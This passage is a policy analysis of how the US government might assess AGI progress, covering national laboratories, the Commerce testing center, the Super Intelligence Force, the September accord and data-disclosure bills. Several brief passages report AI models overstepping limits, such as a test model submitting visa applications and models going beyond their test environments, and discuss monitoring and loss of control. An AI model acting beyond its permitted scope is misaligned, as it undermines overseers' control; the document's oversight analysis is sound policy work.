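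A laboratory could take the same role in an AGI assessment and leave the final paper to an office in Washington, but that office would have to heed the laboratory's experts. In 2002, the Energy Department's centrifuge experts correctly doubted that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges, and most of the other agencies overruled them.

Funding is a more awkward problem, because the laboratories depend on federal sponsors who decide what work to pay for. The Department of Energy's contract for the Berkeley laboratory, for example, requires the contractor to carry out the missions and programs the department assigns. If officials disliked a paper on AGI, they could fund other work instead, without having to censor the next paper.

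The Genesis Mission adds to this pressure. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if Gil is right, laboratories now have a large new source of money that depends on optimism about AI. A laboratory's own managers, as well as officials in Washington, would not welcome a finding that AI was speeding up science less than expected.

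Laboratories can work for other agencies, so an AGI group could have a sponsor outside the Energy Department, such as the Director of National Intelligence, with several years of money agreed in advance. The sponsor could still end the work eventually, but it couldn't easily do so over a single paper. The scientists would also have other laboratory jobs to go back to, and that security would make them more likely to report bad news.

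### A partner of the companies

The department would also have to judge companies that help it. Eleven companies promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The department has also offered its own land for AI data centers, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright called part of "the next Manhattan Project".

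This conflict resembles the Commerce center's but involves much larger sums. Los Alamos also uses OpenAI's models in its own research, so its director would have good reasons to want only mild criticism in a paper on OpenAI's security.

Defenders of the laboratories can reply that lab scientists, like the Commerce center's testers, learn where models fail by working with them. Within the department, the Genesis Mission is also partly separate from NNSA. Gil leads the mission as under secretary for science and NNSA has its own administrator, but two NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, lead Genesis projects.

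An AGI group at a weapons laboratory would therefore need stricter rules than the rest of the laboratory. Its analysts could use the companies' models, but the government should pay the normal price for them. The analysts shouldn't work on Genesis projects at the same time, and their papers should go to the outside sponsor without needing the laboratory director's approval. These rules would cost very little compared with a supercomputer, and Congress could write them into the group's charter before any company offers it free credits.

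## The case for a new body, or for dividing the work

Rules like these would make a weapons laboratory's papers easier to trust, but its physicists would still know little about trade or elections. Every existing agency has a similar gap. The intelligence agencies probably know the most about Chinese developers but write little about American ones. The Commerce center tests models but knows little about war plans. ONA can compare two rivals, but mainly as military powers.

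Each agency also has a main job that could bias its judgment, even if its analysts are honest. The Commerce center promotes the industry it would assess, and the laboratories use tools from the companies they would judge.

A new body with no other job would avoid these conflicts, but it wouldn't stay neutral for long. It would have less to do if AGI turned out to be distant or unimportant, so it would have a reason to find AGI close. It could limit this bias by writing down in advance what evidence would make it push its dates back. Conflicts of interest among its staff would be harder to fix, because it would recruit from the same pool as everyone else. NNCTA's *Current and Historical US Capabilities in Critical Technology Assessment*, part of a report on how the government assesses important technologies, points out that the engineers who know a technology best may have a stake in it or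 work for a company that does.

### Earlier proposals

CNAS's *Mind the Gap* (February 2024) called for an Office of Technology Net Assessment a year before Hegseth ordered ONA's closure. It credits ONA with good work on technology but argues that ONA concentrated on what each trend meant for the US military, when technology increasingly affects the economy too. ONA also had to divide its attention between technology and many other subjects. *Mind the Gap* gives semiconductors, 5G networks and biotechnology as examples of long-term trends that Washington analyzed badly. Like Mahmood's electricity example, these come from hindsight, so they are good evidence that the government missed important trends but weaker evidence that a new office would have caught them.

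An office with that remit would be better suited to assessing AGI than ONA is, because it would cover economic power from the start. The government does not appear to have created one as of early December 2026.

In June 2023, Senators Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a similar body in the Global Technology Leadership Act. The bill would have set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis, where experts from several agencies would use intelligence and commercial data to judge how the United States compared with its rivals in technologies such as AI. Combining the two kinds of data is the bill's most useful idea for AGI, because neither an intelligence estimate nor a public model test does this. The bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

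The National Science Foundation tried a cheaper approach by funding a one-year pilot, the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA). Erica Fuchs, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led academics from several universities, who published their findings in 2023. A network like this can consult leading experts without hiring them, but it can't order an agency to do anything, and its members mostly work with public information.

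According to NNCTA, dozens of agencies have their own missions and often their own policy staff, and they share few of their terms, methods and data, sometimes because of security restrictions. Agencies can also stop collecting useful data. The Defense Logistics Agency once paid the Census Bureau to track certain defense-related products, because trade statistics often record only weight or dollar value. NNCTA could not establish that anything replaced this work, and a 2020 supply chain study had to rely heavily on trade associations, the press and other groups that might have had agendas. An AGI office could have the same trouble establishing basic figures, such as how many advanced chips China has.

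The academics also explained why new technology is harder to assess than science, and their reasons all apply to frontier AI. Scientists publish their results, but companies keep much of what they know to themselves, and some of it has never been written down. A good assessor also needs to understand the science, the economics and the market.

The pilot ended with its report, and no permanent network seems to have replaced it. Academics could still help an AGI office with public questions, such as how automation affects wages. They would be badly placed to write the main assessment, because the most important facts are either secret or held by companies.

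### The body the White House created

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, a few days after the heads of six AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. According to the announcement, quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, the force has to organize federal agencies' work on AI to maintain the US lead. It will also manage the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

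Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also on the force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

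The force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, which ends around February 12, 2027. Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists what the meeting set up:

- a committee on reporting and response under Michael, who will work out how companies should warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems
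- a committee on critical infrastructure under Kupor
- a committee on law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson
- a working group on carrying out the accord, under Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director at the time
- a study of AI's risks, led by David Sacks.

The White House does not appear to have announced any dedicated staff for the task force, whose leaders all have other full-time jobs. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids and other vital systems, had no visible part in the project. This is odd, because the task force has a committee on critical infrastructure.

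The force's early work was mostly about incidents. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that the force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Four days later, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force was focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. As of early December, the force does not appear to have published any analysis.

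### The science advisers' risk report

The study under Sacks is the closest thing the task force has to an assessment. The task force commissioned it from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside advisers that traces its history to 1957. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

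Most of this concerns dangers that already exist. The advisers might look further ahead when they discuss model control, since they could hardly discuss it well without asking whether people will be able to control much more capable systems. But none of the subjects requires a comparison with China, and companies will report effects on workers and the economy to the Labor Department. The council could therefore write an excellent report without estimating how long an American lead would last or what it would be worth.

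The force may write something broader itself. Before the first meeting, the Wall Street Journal said the force would have 120 days to report on AI's "risks and opportunities" and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to an excerpt in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Opportunities could include economic growth and military power. But four months is barely enough time to gather what agencies already know, let alone commission new studies and run war games.

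In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, predicts that the companies will set up an organization to regulate themselves, as American stockbrokers have. Nguyen expects the task force to then assess whether that organization's rules could hurt the US position against China. If Nguyen is right, the task force will do a small net assessment of a single policy.

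Turning the force into a long-range assessment office would probably be a mistake. Trump told it to make sure America keeps its lead, so staff who concluded that the lead was shrinking would be reporting their own leaders' failure. Its 120-day term is also a problem, because a body that may close in February can't keep a 20-year assessment up to date.

The force would make a much better reader of such an assessment. Its leaders can reach the president directly, and its members have influence over intelligence, weapons research, federal hiring and the Treasury. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has to report by January 31, 2027, about two weeks before the force's term ends. As an inexpensive trial of the idea, a few analysts could compare that report with the science advisers' and tell Clayton where the two differ and which questions both leave out.

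### A small office that relies on others

A new body could share the work with existing agencies. One agency could collect data from the companies, others could test models and study foreign programs, and a small office could assess the combined findings. Nobody appears to have proposed this in detail for AGI, but the agencies' existing duties suggest how it might work.

| What the office needs to know | Who could supply it |
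|---|---|
| What American companies' best models can do, including unreleased ones | The Commerce center |
| How much AI speeds up the companies' research | The Commerce center, from figures that companies agree to share |
| What Chinese developers have and are planning | The CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies |
| How easily a rival could steal an American model | The NSA's AI Security Center |
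| Whether AI is speeding up physics, biology or weapons design | The national laboratories |
| What a lead would be worth in a war | ONA |
| What a lead would be worth to the economy | Economists at the Treasury and Labor departments |

If Congress created a new regulator, as several bills propose, it could take over the collection of company data.

Suppose the president asks how long a US company's lead would last after it automates its research. The Commerce center reports that AI has doubled the company's pace of research. The NSA thinks a determined spy agency could steal the company's model within a year, and the CIA thinks Beijing would try. These findings aren't enough to answer the question, so the small office would have to decide whether a year at double speed would extend the lead more than the theft would shorten it, and whether a Chinese developer has enough chips to make good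 use of a stolen model. It might also notice that the CIA had assumed Beijing knew about the breakthrough, when the company had kept it secret.

Dividing the work among agencies uses each one for what it does best. It also gives the office several sources, so a bias in one is less likely to reach the final paper. For example, a Commerce official who wants the US lead over China to look large would have to answer a China analyst with different evidence.

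The biggest danger in dividing the work is that the agencies' figures won't be comparable. The Commerce center measures the gap between American and Chinese models in months, and an intelligence agency might measure it in chips. One agency might date a model from the end of its training and another from its release. The small office would have to set common definitions before asking for any figures, and NNCTA found that agencies seldom manage this.

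The office could also repeat the mistake of the RAND analysts who overestimated Soviet bombers because nobody had told them about the engines. An office that sees only finished summaries can't know what they leave out. It would need the right to see the underlying data and several people with enough technical experience to question the figures. The president would have to give agencies a deadline for answering the office's questions, or they would deal with their own bosses' requests first.

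The White House science office shows the risk of relying on persuasion. By law it advises the president and coordinates science policy across the government, on a budget that has ranged from about $5 million to $10 million over several decades. It has no power over other agencies. According to NNCTA, it has sometimes gained influence by working with the White House budget office, which can approve or refuse agencies' spending. A small AGI office would probably need a similar ally.

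Nguyen would divide the work for a different purpose. Nguyen wants the force to choose a national laboratory or a federally funded research center, such as Sandia or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to help decide which safety risks the companies measure. Nguyen thinks the companies, if left alone, would measure only whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. Nguyen considers this list too narrow, but it includes how far AI has taken over AI research, which may be the hardest figure for an AGI office to get elsewhere.

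### The TRAINS taskforce

The government already divides some AI testing in this way. In November 2024 the Commerce center, then called the AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its members came from:

- the Pentagon, including its AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
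- the National Institutes of Health.

The members planned to develop new tests and assess risks together in fields such as nuclear security, biology, cybersecurity and conventional weapons. Working together makes sense because a testing center with a small staff can't employ its own experts on plutonium and viruses, and an agency that has such experts may know little about testing language models.

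TRAINS has lasted, which is an achievement for a group created two months before a change of administration. It kept going when Lutnick renamed the center and changed its focus in 2025. It is hard to tell what else it has achieved, because it doesn't appear to have published an assessment under its own name and its most useful work may be secret.

The release of Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 is the best public evidence of the TRAINS taskforce's limits. According to the Institute for Progress, CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, still had no access to the model weeks later. Anthropic decided who could use the model, so TRAINS may not be to blame. But membership in the taskforce evidently didn't guarantee that an agency would get what it needed in an emergency.

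TRAINS also has nobody whose job is to combine the results into a judgment about the country's position. Nuclear and cyber experts can each report on the risks in their own field, and the president could still learn nothing about how long an American lead would last.

### What the National Counterterrorism Center got right and wrong

The Federation of American Scientists modeled its suggested government-wide hub on the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which has staff who combine information from other agencies. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA had learned that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not tell the FBI for well over a year. The CIA worked abroad while the FBI worked at home, and nobody was responsible for combining their information.

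President George W. Bush announced a joint center for analyzing terrorist threats in January 2003, and it opened that May. It became the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) in 2004, first by presidential order and then by law. The law made it the government's main organization for analyzing intelligence on international terrorism and allowed it to receive information from domestic agencies. Analysts on loan from the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere work in the same building and run a shared database of known and suspected terrorists, which feeds the government's watchlist.

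An AGI office would face much the same split between foreign and domestic information. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) is good evidence that Congress can give one office access to both, and that agencies will share a lot when the law and the president require it. It's weaker evidence about getting information from companies, because the law that created the NCTC brought together information the government already had.

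The NCTC's worst public failure came on Christmas Day in 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up a plane near Detroit with a bomb in his underwear. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him the month before, and the NSA had intercepts that pointed to an attack involving a Nigerian, but nobody connected the two. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2010 report identified 14 points of failure across the government and found that the center did not see itself as solely responsible for piecing together terrorist threats.

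By then most of the relevant agencies were sharing information, but that wasn't enough, because each could assume that another would follow up. The same thing could happen with AGI if the Commerce center, the CIA and the NSA each sent in a worrying report and then went back to their usual work. A divided system would need one named person responsible for writing and signing the final answer.

Counterterrorism analysts have the advantage that new plots and attacks regularly test their judgments. An AGI office might have to wait years to learn that its forecast for 2035 was wrong, so it would also need to make some short-term predictions and track their accuracy.

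### Whether a new office would arrive too late

Critics of a new body can point out that it would need money, a building, a director and secure computers before it could write anything. New employees would then have to wait for security clearances. If AGI arrives within a few years, as some forecasters expect, the office might not open until afterward. The Global Technology Leadership Act supports this objection, because the bill, which proposed a new office, had still not become law a year and a half after its introduction.

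But governments can move much faster when they borrow staff from existing agencies. The joint terrorism center opened about three months after Bush announced it, because its first analysts already worked for other agencies. The Super Intelligence Force went from announcement to charter in 11 days, though that was easier because it had no staff. A president could similarly order ten or fifteen cleared analysts and engineers to work together on AGI and ask for a short first paper within six months.

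The existing agencies wouldn't necessarily be quicker than a new office, because rebuilding any of them would also take time. ONA has lost its senior director's post, the National Intelligence Council has lost many of its experienced officers, and the Commerce center has no permanent director. The council or the center could still produce part of an assessment sooner than a new office that had to hire everyone from outside, so speed is a good reason to use their people even if the office is new.

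Analysts on loan from other agencies take a risk if they write that their home agency is wrong, because it decides on their promotions and can call them back. Agencies may also be reluctant to lend their best people. A president who creates an office by order can close it just as easily.

The sensible course would be to start with borrowed analysts under a presidential order and ask Congress for a permanent office while they work. Congress could read the first paper before deciding how large the office should be. If the agencies had refused to hand over data, the paper could list what was missing, so lawmakers would know which powers to put in the bill.

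## Access to the companies' data

Even if every agency cooperated, the government would still lack much of the information the office would need. Frontier developers know how capable their unreleased models are and how much of their research AI now does, and they mostly decide for themselves what to tell officials.

### Five levels of access

An outsider can study a company's AI at five levels, and each is harder to reach than the one above it:

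1. Public information. This includes research papers, prices and the safety reports that companies publish with their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so there should be more of it in future.
2. Use of a released model. Anyone can run tests on a model that is on sale or free to download. The Commerce center assessed DeepSeek V4 at this level.
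3. Testing before release. Evaluators get a model some weeks before customers do, often without its safeguards.
4. Testing of unreleased internal models. A company may use a model for its own work for months before selling it, or never sell it at all.
5. Internal records. These would show how much computing power the company has and what it uses it for, how much of its research AI does, and which security incidents it has had.

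An office that looks years ahead depends mostly on the last two. Suppose a company finishes a model on January 1, starts using it for AI research, and plans to give it to outside partners on June 30. Evaluators who get it 30 days before the partners first see it on May 31, when the company has already used it for five months. That delay is about as long as the gap between American and Chinese models, which the office would be trying to measure. The Commerce center's estimates this year put Chinese models four to eight months behind, based mostly on models that were on the market.

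Testing the internal model would remove the blind spot, but it wouldn't explain why the company was improving. Progress that came from buying more chips should slow when the company runs short of money or electricity, while progress that came from AI finding better ways to train models could speed up. The model's test scores might be the same in both cases, so the office would need the company's records to tell them apart.

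The same records would show whether the company was using its model for research. A model that does well on programming tests might be doing half of the company's research or hardly any, depending on how many copies the company can run and how much its scientists trust the results. Records of security incidents matter because one successful theft could end the lead.

### The Commerce center's agreements

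The government's best route to unreleased models is a set of voluntary agreements between AI companies and the Commerce center. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two, which the center announced in August 2024. The center has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

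NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let the center test a model before its public release, assess it again afterward and do other research with the company. By May the center had completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because evaluators can't tell what a model is able to do if it refuses every dangerous request.

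Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments". Under its mandate, the center leads only unclassified tests, so another agency would presumably lead the classified ones.

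One stated purpose of the agreements is to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". An AGI office would want the test results for a similar purpose. But NIST's description of the agreements covers testing models and sharing information, and doesn't mention regular figures on computing power or research automation. A company could let the center test every model it builds without disclosing those figures.

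NIST's announcement includes no terms for withdrawal. Since the agreements are voluntary, a company can presumably leave, perhaps after a notice period, without breaking any law. It could also stay and send fewer models, or send them later, and outsiders would probably not find out. A developer would be most tempted to do this when its newest model was unusually powerful, which is when an AGI office would most want to see it.

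The government can also change the terms. The center renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements after less than two years. Such changes matter little for a single test, but an office comparing 2026 with 2031 needs the same figures every year.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The signatories want binding rules, so they have a reason to stress the failures of voluntary ones. Still, the center's 40 evaluations don't disprove the complaint, because the companies chose which models to offer.

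### What section 3 of the June order does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to set up a system for early government access to powerful models: the Treasury Secretary, the head of the Pentagon (acting through the NSA director) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the CISA director). The Commerce Department, which already had agreements with the companies, got only a consulting role.

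The system works like this:

1. The officials develop a classified benchmark, which measures how good a model is at advanced hacking and other cyber tasks. They may share results with developers where appropriate.
2. They set a threshold on the benchmark. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
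3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The access comes with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and use.
5. The developer and the government may together choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early.

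The section ends with a provision that nothing in it authorizes the government to require a license, advance clearance or a permit to develop or release a model. The order doesn't compel disclosure, but this wording doesn't rule out compulsory disclosure under another law.

The choice of benchmark is a serious weakness for long-range assessment, because the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing AI experiments but only fair at hacking. The timing is also awkward, because the 30 days depend on a planned release and a company may not plan to release an internal model. The developer could still ask for a ruling while the model is in development, but has little reason to.

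An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days rather than 30. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the cut as a probable compromise between officials worried about security and officials who feared harming the industry. The cut would matter to anyone studying research automation. Evaluators have to let an AI work for several weeks to learn whether it can finish a multiweek project unaided, so a single attempt could use up most of the 30 days.

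CSIS doubts that the order will change much in practice, because the five companies with Commerce agreements already shared their models before release. It thinks the order mainly extends that practice to more agencies. This benefits the NSA, which might otherwise have had to ask Commerce. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

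The officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Under the framework, officials may therefore ask companies for more or less than the order mentions.

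Government review of frontier models may also be less voluntary than it looks. Hess (2026) listed this as an open question in July, in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If companies do need informal approval, officials could ask for more data in exchange, though they would have this leverage only over models a company wants to sell.

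### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
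- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people.

The accord would produce much of the information an AGI office needs, including some about models still in training. But the reports go to each company's board, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

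On December 3, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which called the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported January dates for control standards and board reviews.

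The auditors could become useful sources of information, since they will have to see how a company monitors its models in order to judge it. The government could ask the companies to let auditors confirm a few extra figures, such as the share of computing power that goes to research. The companies would have to agree to this, because they currently choose and pay the auditors.

Records of security incidents are the most likely to reach the government soon, because the task force's committee under Emil Michael is working out how companies should report them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have already disclosed cases in which models went beyond their test environments. An AGI office would also want reports of less newsworthy events, such as a failed attempt to copy a model's weights.

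### Powers to compel disclosure

The government may already have one way to demand this information. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. The Commerce Department uses it for industrial-base surveys, which companies are required to answer. Past surveys have asked about production, suppliers and customers. A survey of frontier developers could ask how many advanced chips each one uses and how it divides them between research and serving customers.

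President Biden's 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the act in a similar way. It required companies training the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration does not appear to have used the act to get such reports from AI developers.

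A survey under the Defense Production Act would be well suited to counting chips but worse at measuring research automation, because each company could define the term differently and officials couldn't easily check the answers. Companies might also argue in court that their research methods have too little to do with defense production. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically, so the power to conduct surveys could lapse partway through a long series.

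Congressional committees can also subpoena records. Hashim and colleagues think subpoenas for Nvidia's board are likely after hearings on the diversion of its chips to China. A subpoena can reveal the facts of one scandal, but it's a poor way to collect the same figures every quarter.

Three bills would give the government more regular access. As of December 4, 2026, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a company would have to reveal and to whom. The table also includes two other proposals, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill from 2025 and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

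| Proposal | What companies would have to reveal | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Representative Lori Trahan) | Enough for an outside evaluation of their advanced models | Independent verification organizations, overseen by the regulator |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Enough for the regulator to approve a model before release | Independent verification organizations and the regulator |
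| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Their models, before internal use as well as before release, and probably data on growth in capabilities | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Code, weights, training data and training details, on request | The Energy Department |
| Cantwell's framework | Known risks and safety incidents | The public for risks; not settled for incidents |

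The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three newer bills, with no binding federal safety standards. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies the original version as H.R. 9925. It appears to be the measure that *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described as requiring transparency, incident reports and outside audits. The incident reports would help an AGI office, but audits by private organizations would help less unless the regulator could see the evidence behind them.

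The MONITOR Act would give officials more leverage, because a company couldn't release an advanced model without their approval. But it has the same weakness as the June order. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the approval requirement applies to releasing a model, so a company that kept its best model for research might have little to submit.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to providing what the office needs. Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) proposed the draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The Commerce center could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. To enforce such a limit, the center would have to collect regular data on capabilities and computing power.

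Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators might not have full access until December 2028, by which time a company could have automated most of its research. The sponsors of all these bills would have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Democratic control should help the bills get a hearing, but the president can still veto them.

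Cantwell's framework has no bill text yet. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that companies would have to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction. An AGI office would want to hear about such an event immediately, but it would also want routine figures from the years before it, showing how AI's share of the research grew from month to month.

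In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This proposal addresses research speed-up more directly than the others. It could also stand alone as a short reporting law, which might pass sooner than a licensing system.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

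Some of the best evidence on research automation may never appear in a company's records. For example, a spreadsheet could show that AI agents ran 80 percent of last month's experiments, but not whether people still chose all the important ones. Someone who worked alongside the researchers could ask them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in an essay in the fall of 2026 that companies accept embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the most advanced AI development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators voluntarily.

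An embedded evaluator could collect the measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed, such as how researchers spend their time. The evaluator could also notice changes that nobody thought to include in a survey, such as senior scientists no longer reading the AI's code.

Access to the data depends heavily on whom the evaluators work for. Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would be government staff, while Anthropic describes its current evaluators as independent. Independent evaluators could publish a fair judgment of a company's safety and still lack permission to give its research figures to the government. Anthropic could change this without waiting for Congress by letting its evaluators answer a fixed list of questions from the Commerce center every quarter.

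Amodei has an interest in the result because Anthropic has already accepted evaluators, so a law imposing them on every company would change more for its rivals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. None of that makes embedded evaluators a bad idea, but the office would learn little about other companies from one willing company's figures. It couldn't even be sure that Anthropic was furthest ahead in automating research.

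### Who could answer the sample question today

Estimating how long a US company's lead would last, and what it would be worth, requires six kinds of information. The existing agencies can already get some of it.

| Input | Who can get closest today | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased capabilities | The Commerce center; the NSA for hacking ability | Models that companies don't offer for testing |
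| US companies' computing power and its uses | Nobody regularly; the Commerce Department could ask | The share that goes to research |
| Research speed-up | Nobody regularly; the Commerce center could ask | Almost all of it |
| Security against theft and sabotage | The NSA, at companies that cooperate | Unwilling companies, and thefts nobody has noticed |
| Foreign programs | The intelligence agencies; the Commerce center for released Chinese models | Chinese developers' internal models and hidden chips |
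| Military and economic effects | ONA for war; the Treasury and Labor departments for the economy | Reliable figures on how long the lead would last |

The Commerce center has the best access to company data, mainly because companies already send it their models. The NSA has the second-best access and knows more about security, but the law limits how intelligence agencies can collect information about American companies. The national laboratories have good access to finished models but do not regularly see the companies' research. ONA and a new body would have to rely on others for data or negotiate their own agreements.

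The foreign half of the comparison also depends partly on data from American companies. Nvidia's sales records are among the best evidence of how many advanced chips could have reached China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on whether he had really counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a company at the center of the diversion case. Huang said he had not known that chips were going to China through Megaspeed. An analyst who relied on Nvidia's assurances could have badly underestimated China's computing power, and the Commerce center's tests of Chinese models wouldn't necessarily have revealed the mistake.

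The most damaging gap in the data is how much AI speeds up research, because this affects both how fast a lead would grow and how much a stolen model would be worth to the thief. Without a figure for it, the office would have to give the president a very wide range of estimates.

### Whether Commerce could pass the data on

An office outside Commerce could avoid all these negotiations if the Commerce center sent it the data. This should mostly work for test results. Evaluators from other agencies already take part in the center's tests, so companies know that people outside Commerce will see how their models perform.

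Companies' internal records are harder to share. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorizes it. The main worry is disclosure outside the government, but Commerce's lawyers would probably want written authority before sending such records to another agency. Survey answers would need similar care, because the Defense Production Act has its own confidentiality rule for information that companies submit. The Freedom of Information Act is less of a problem because it lets agencies withhold confidential business information from the public.

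A company could share its data on terms stricter than any of these laws. The June order provides for limits on use as well as disclosure, and a company could agree to a test of its model's hacking ability on condition that the results be used for nothing else. Even with H.R. 9363's ban on using shared data for regulation, the president might propose a rule after reading the office's paper, and a cautious company would consider that before answering.

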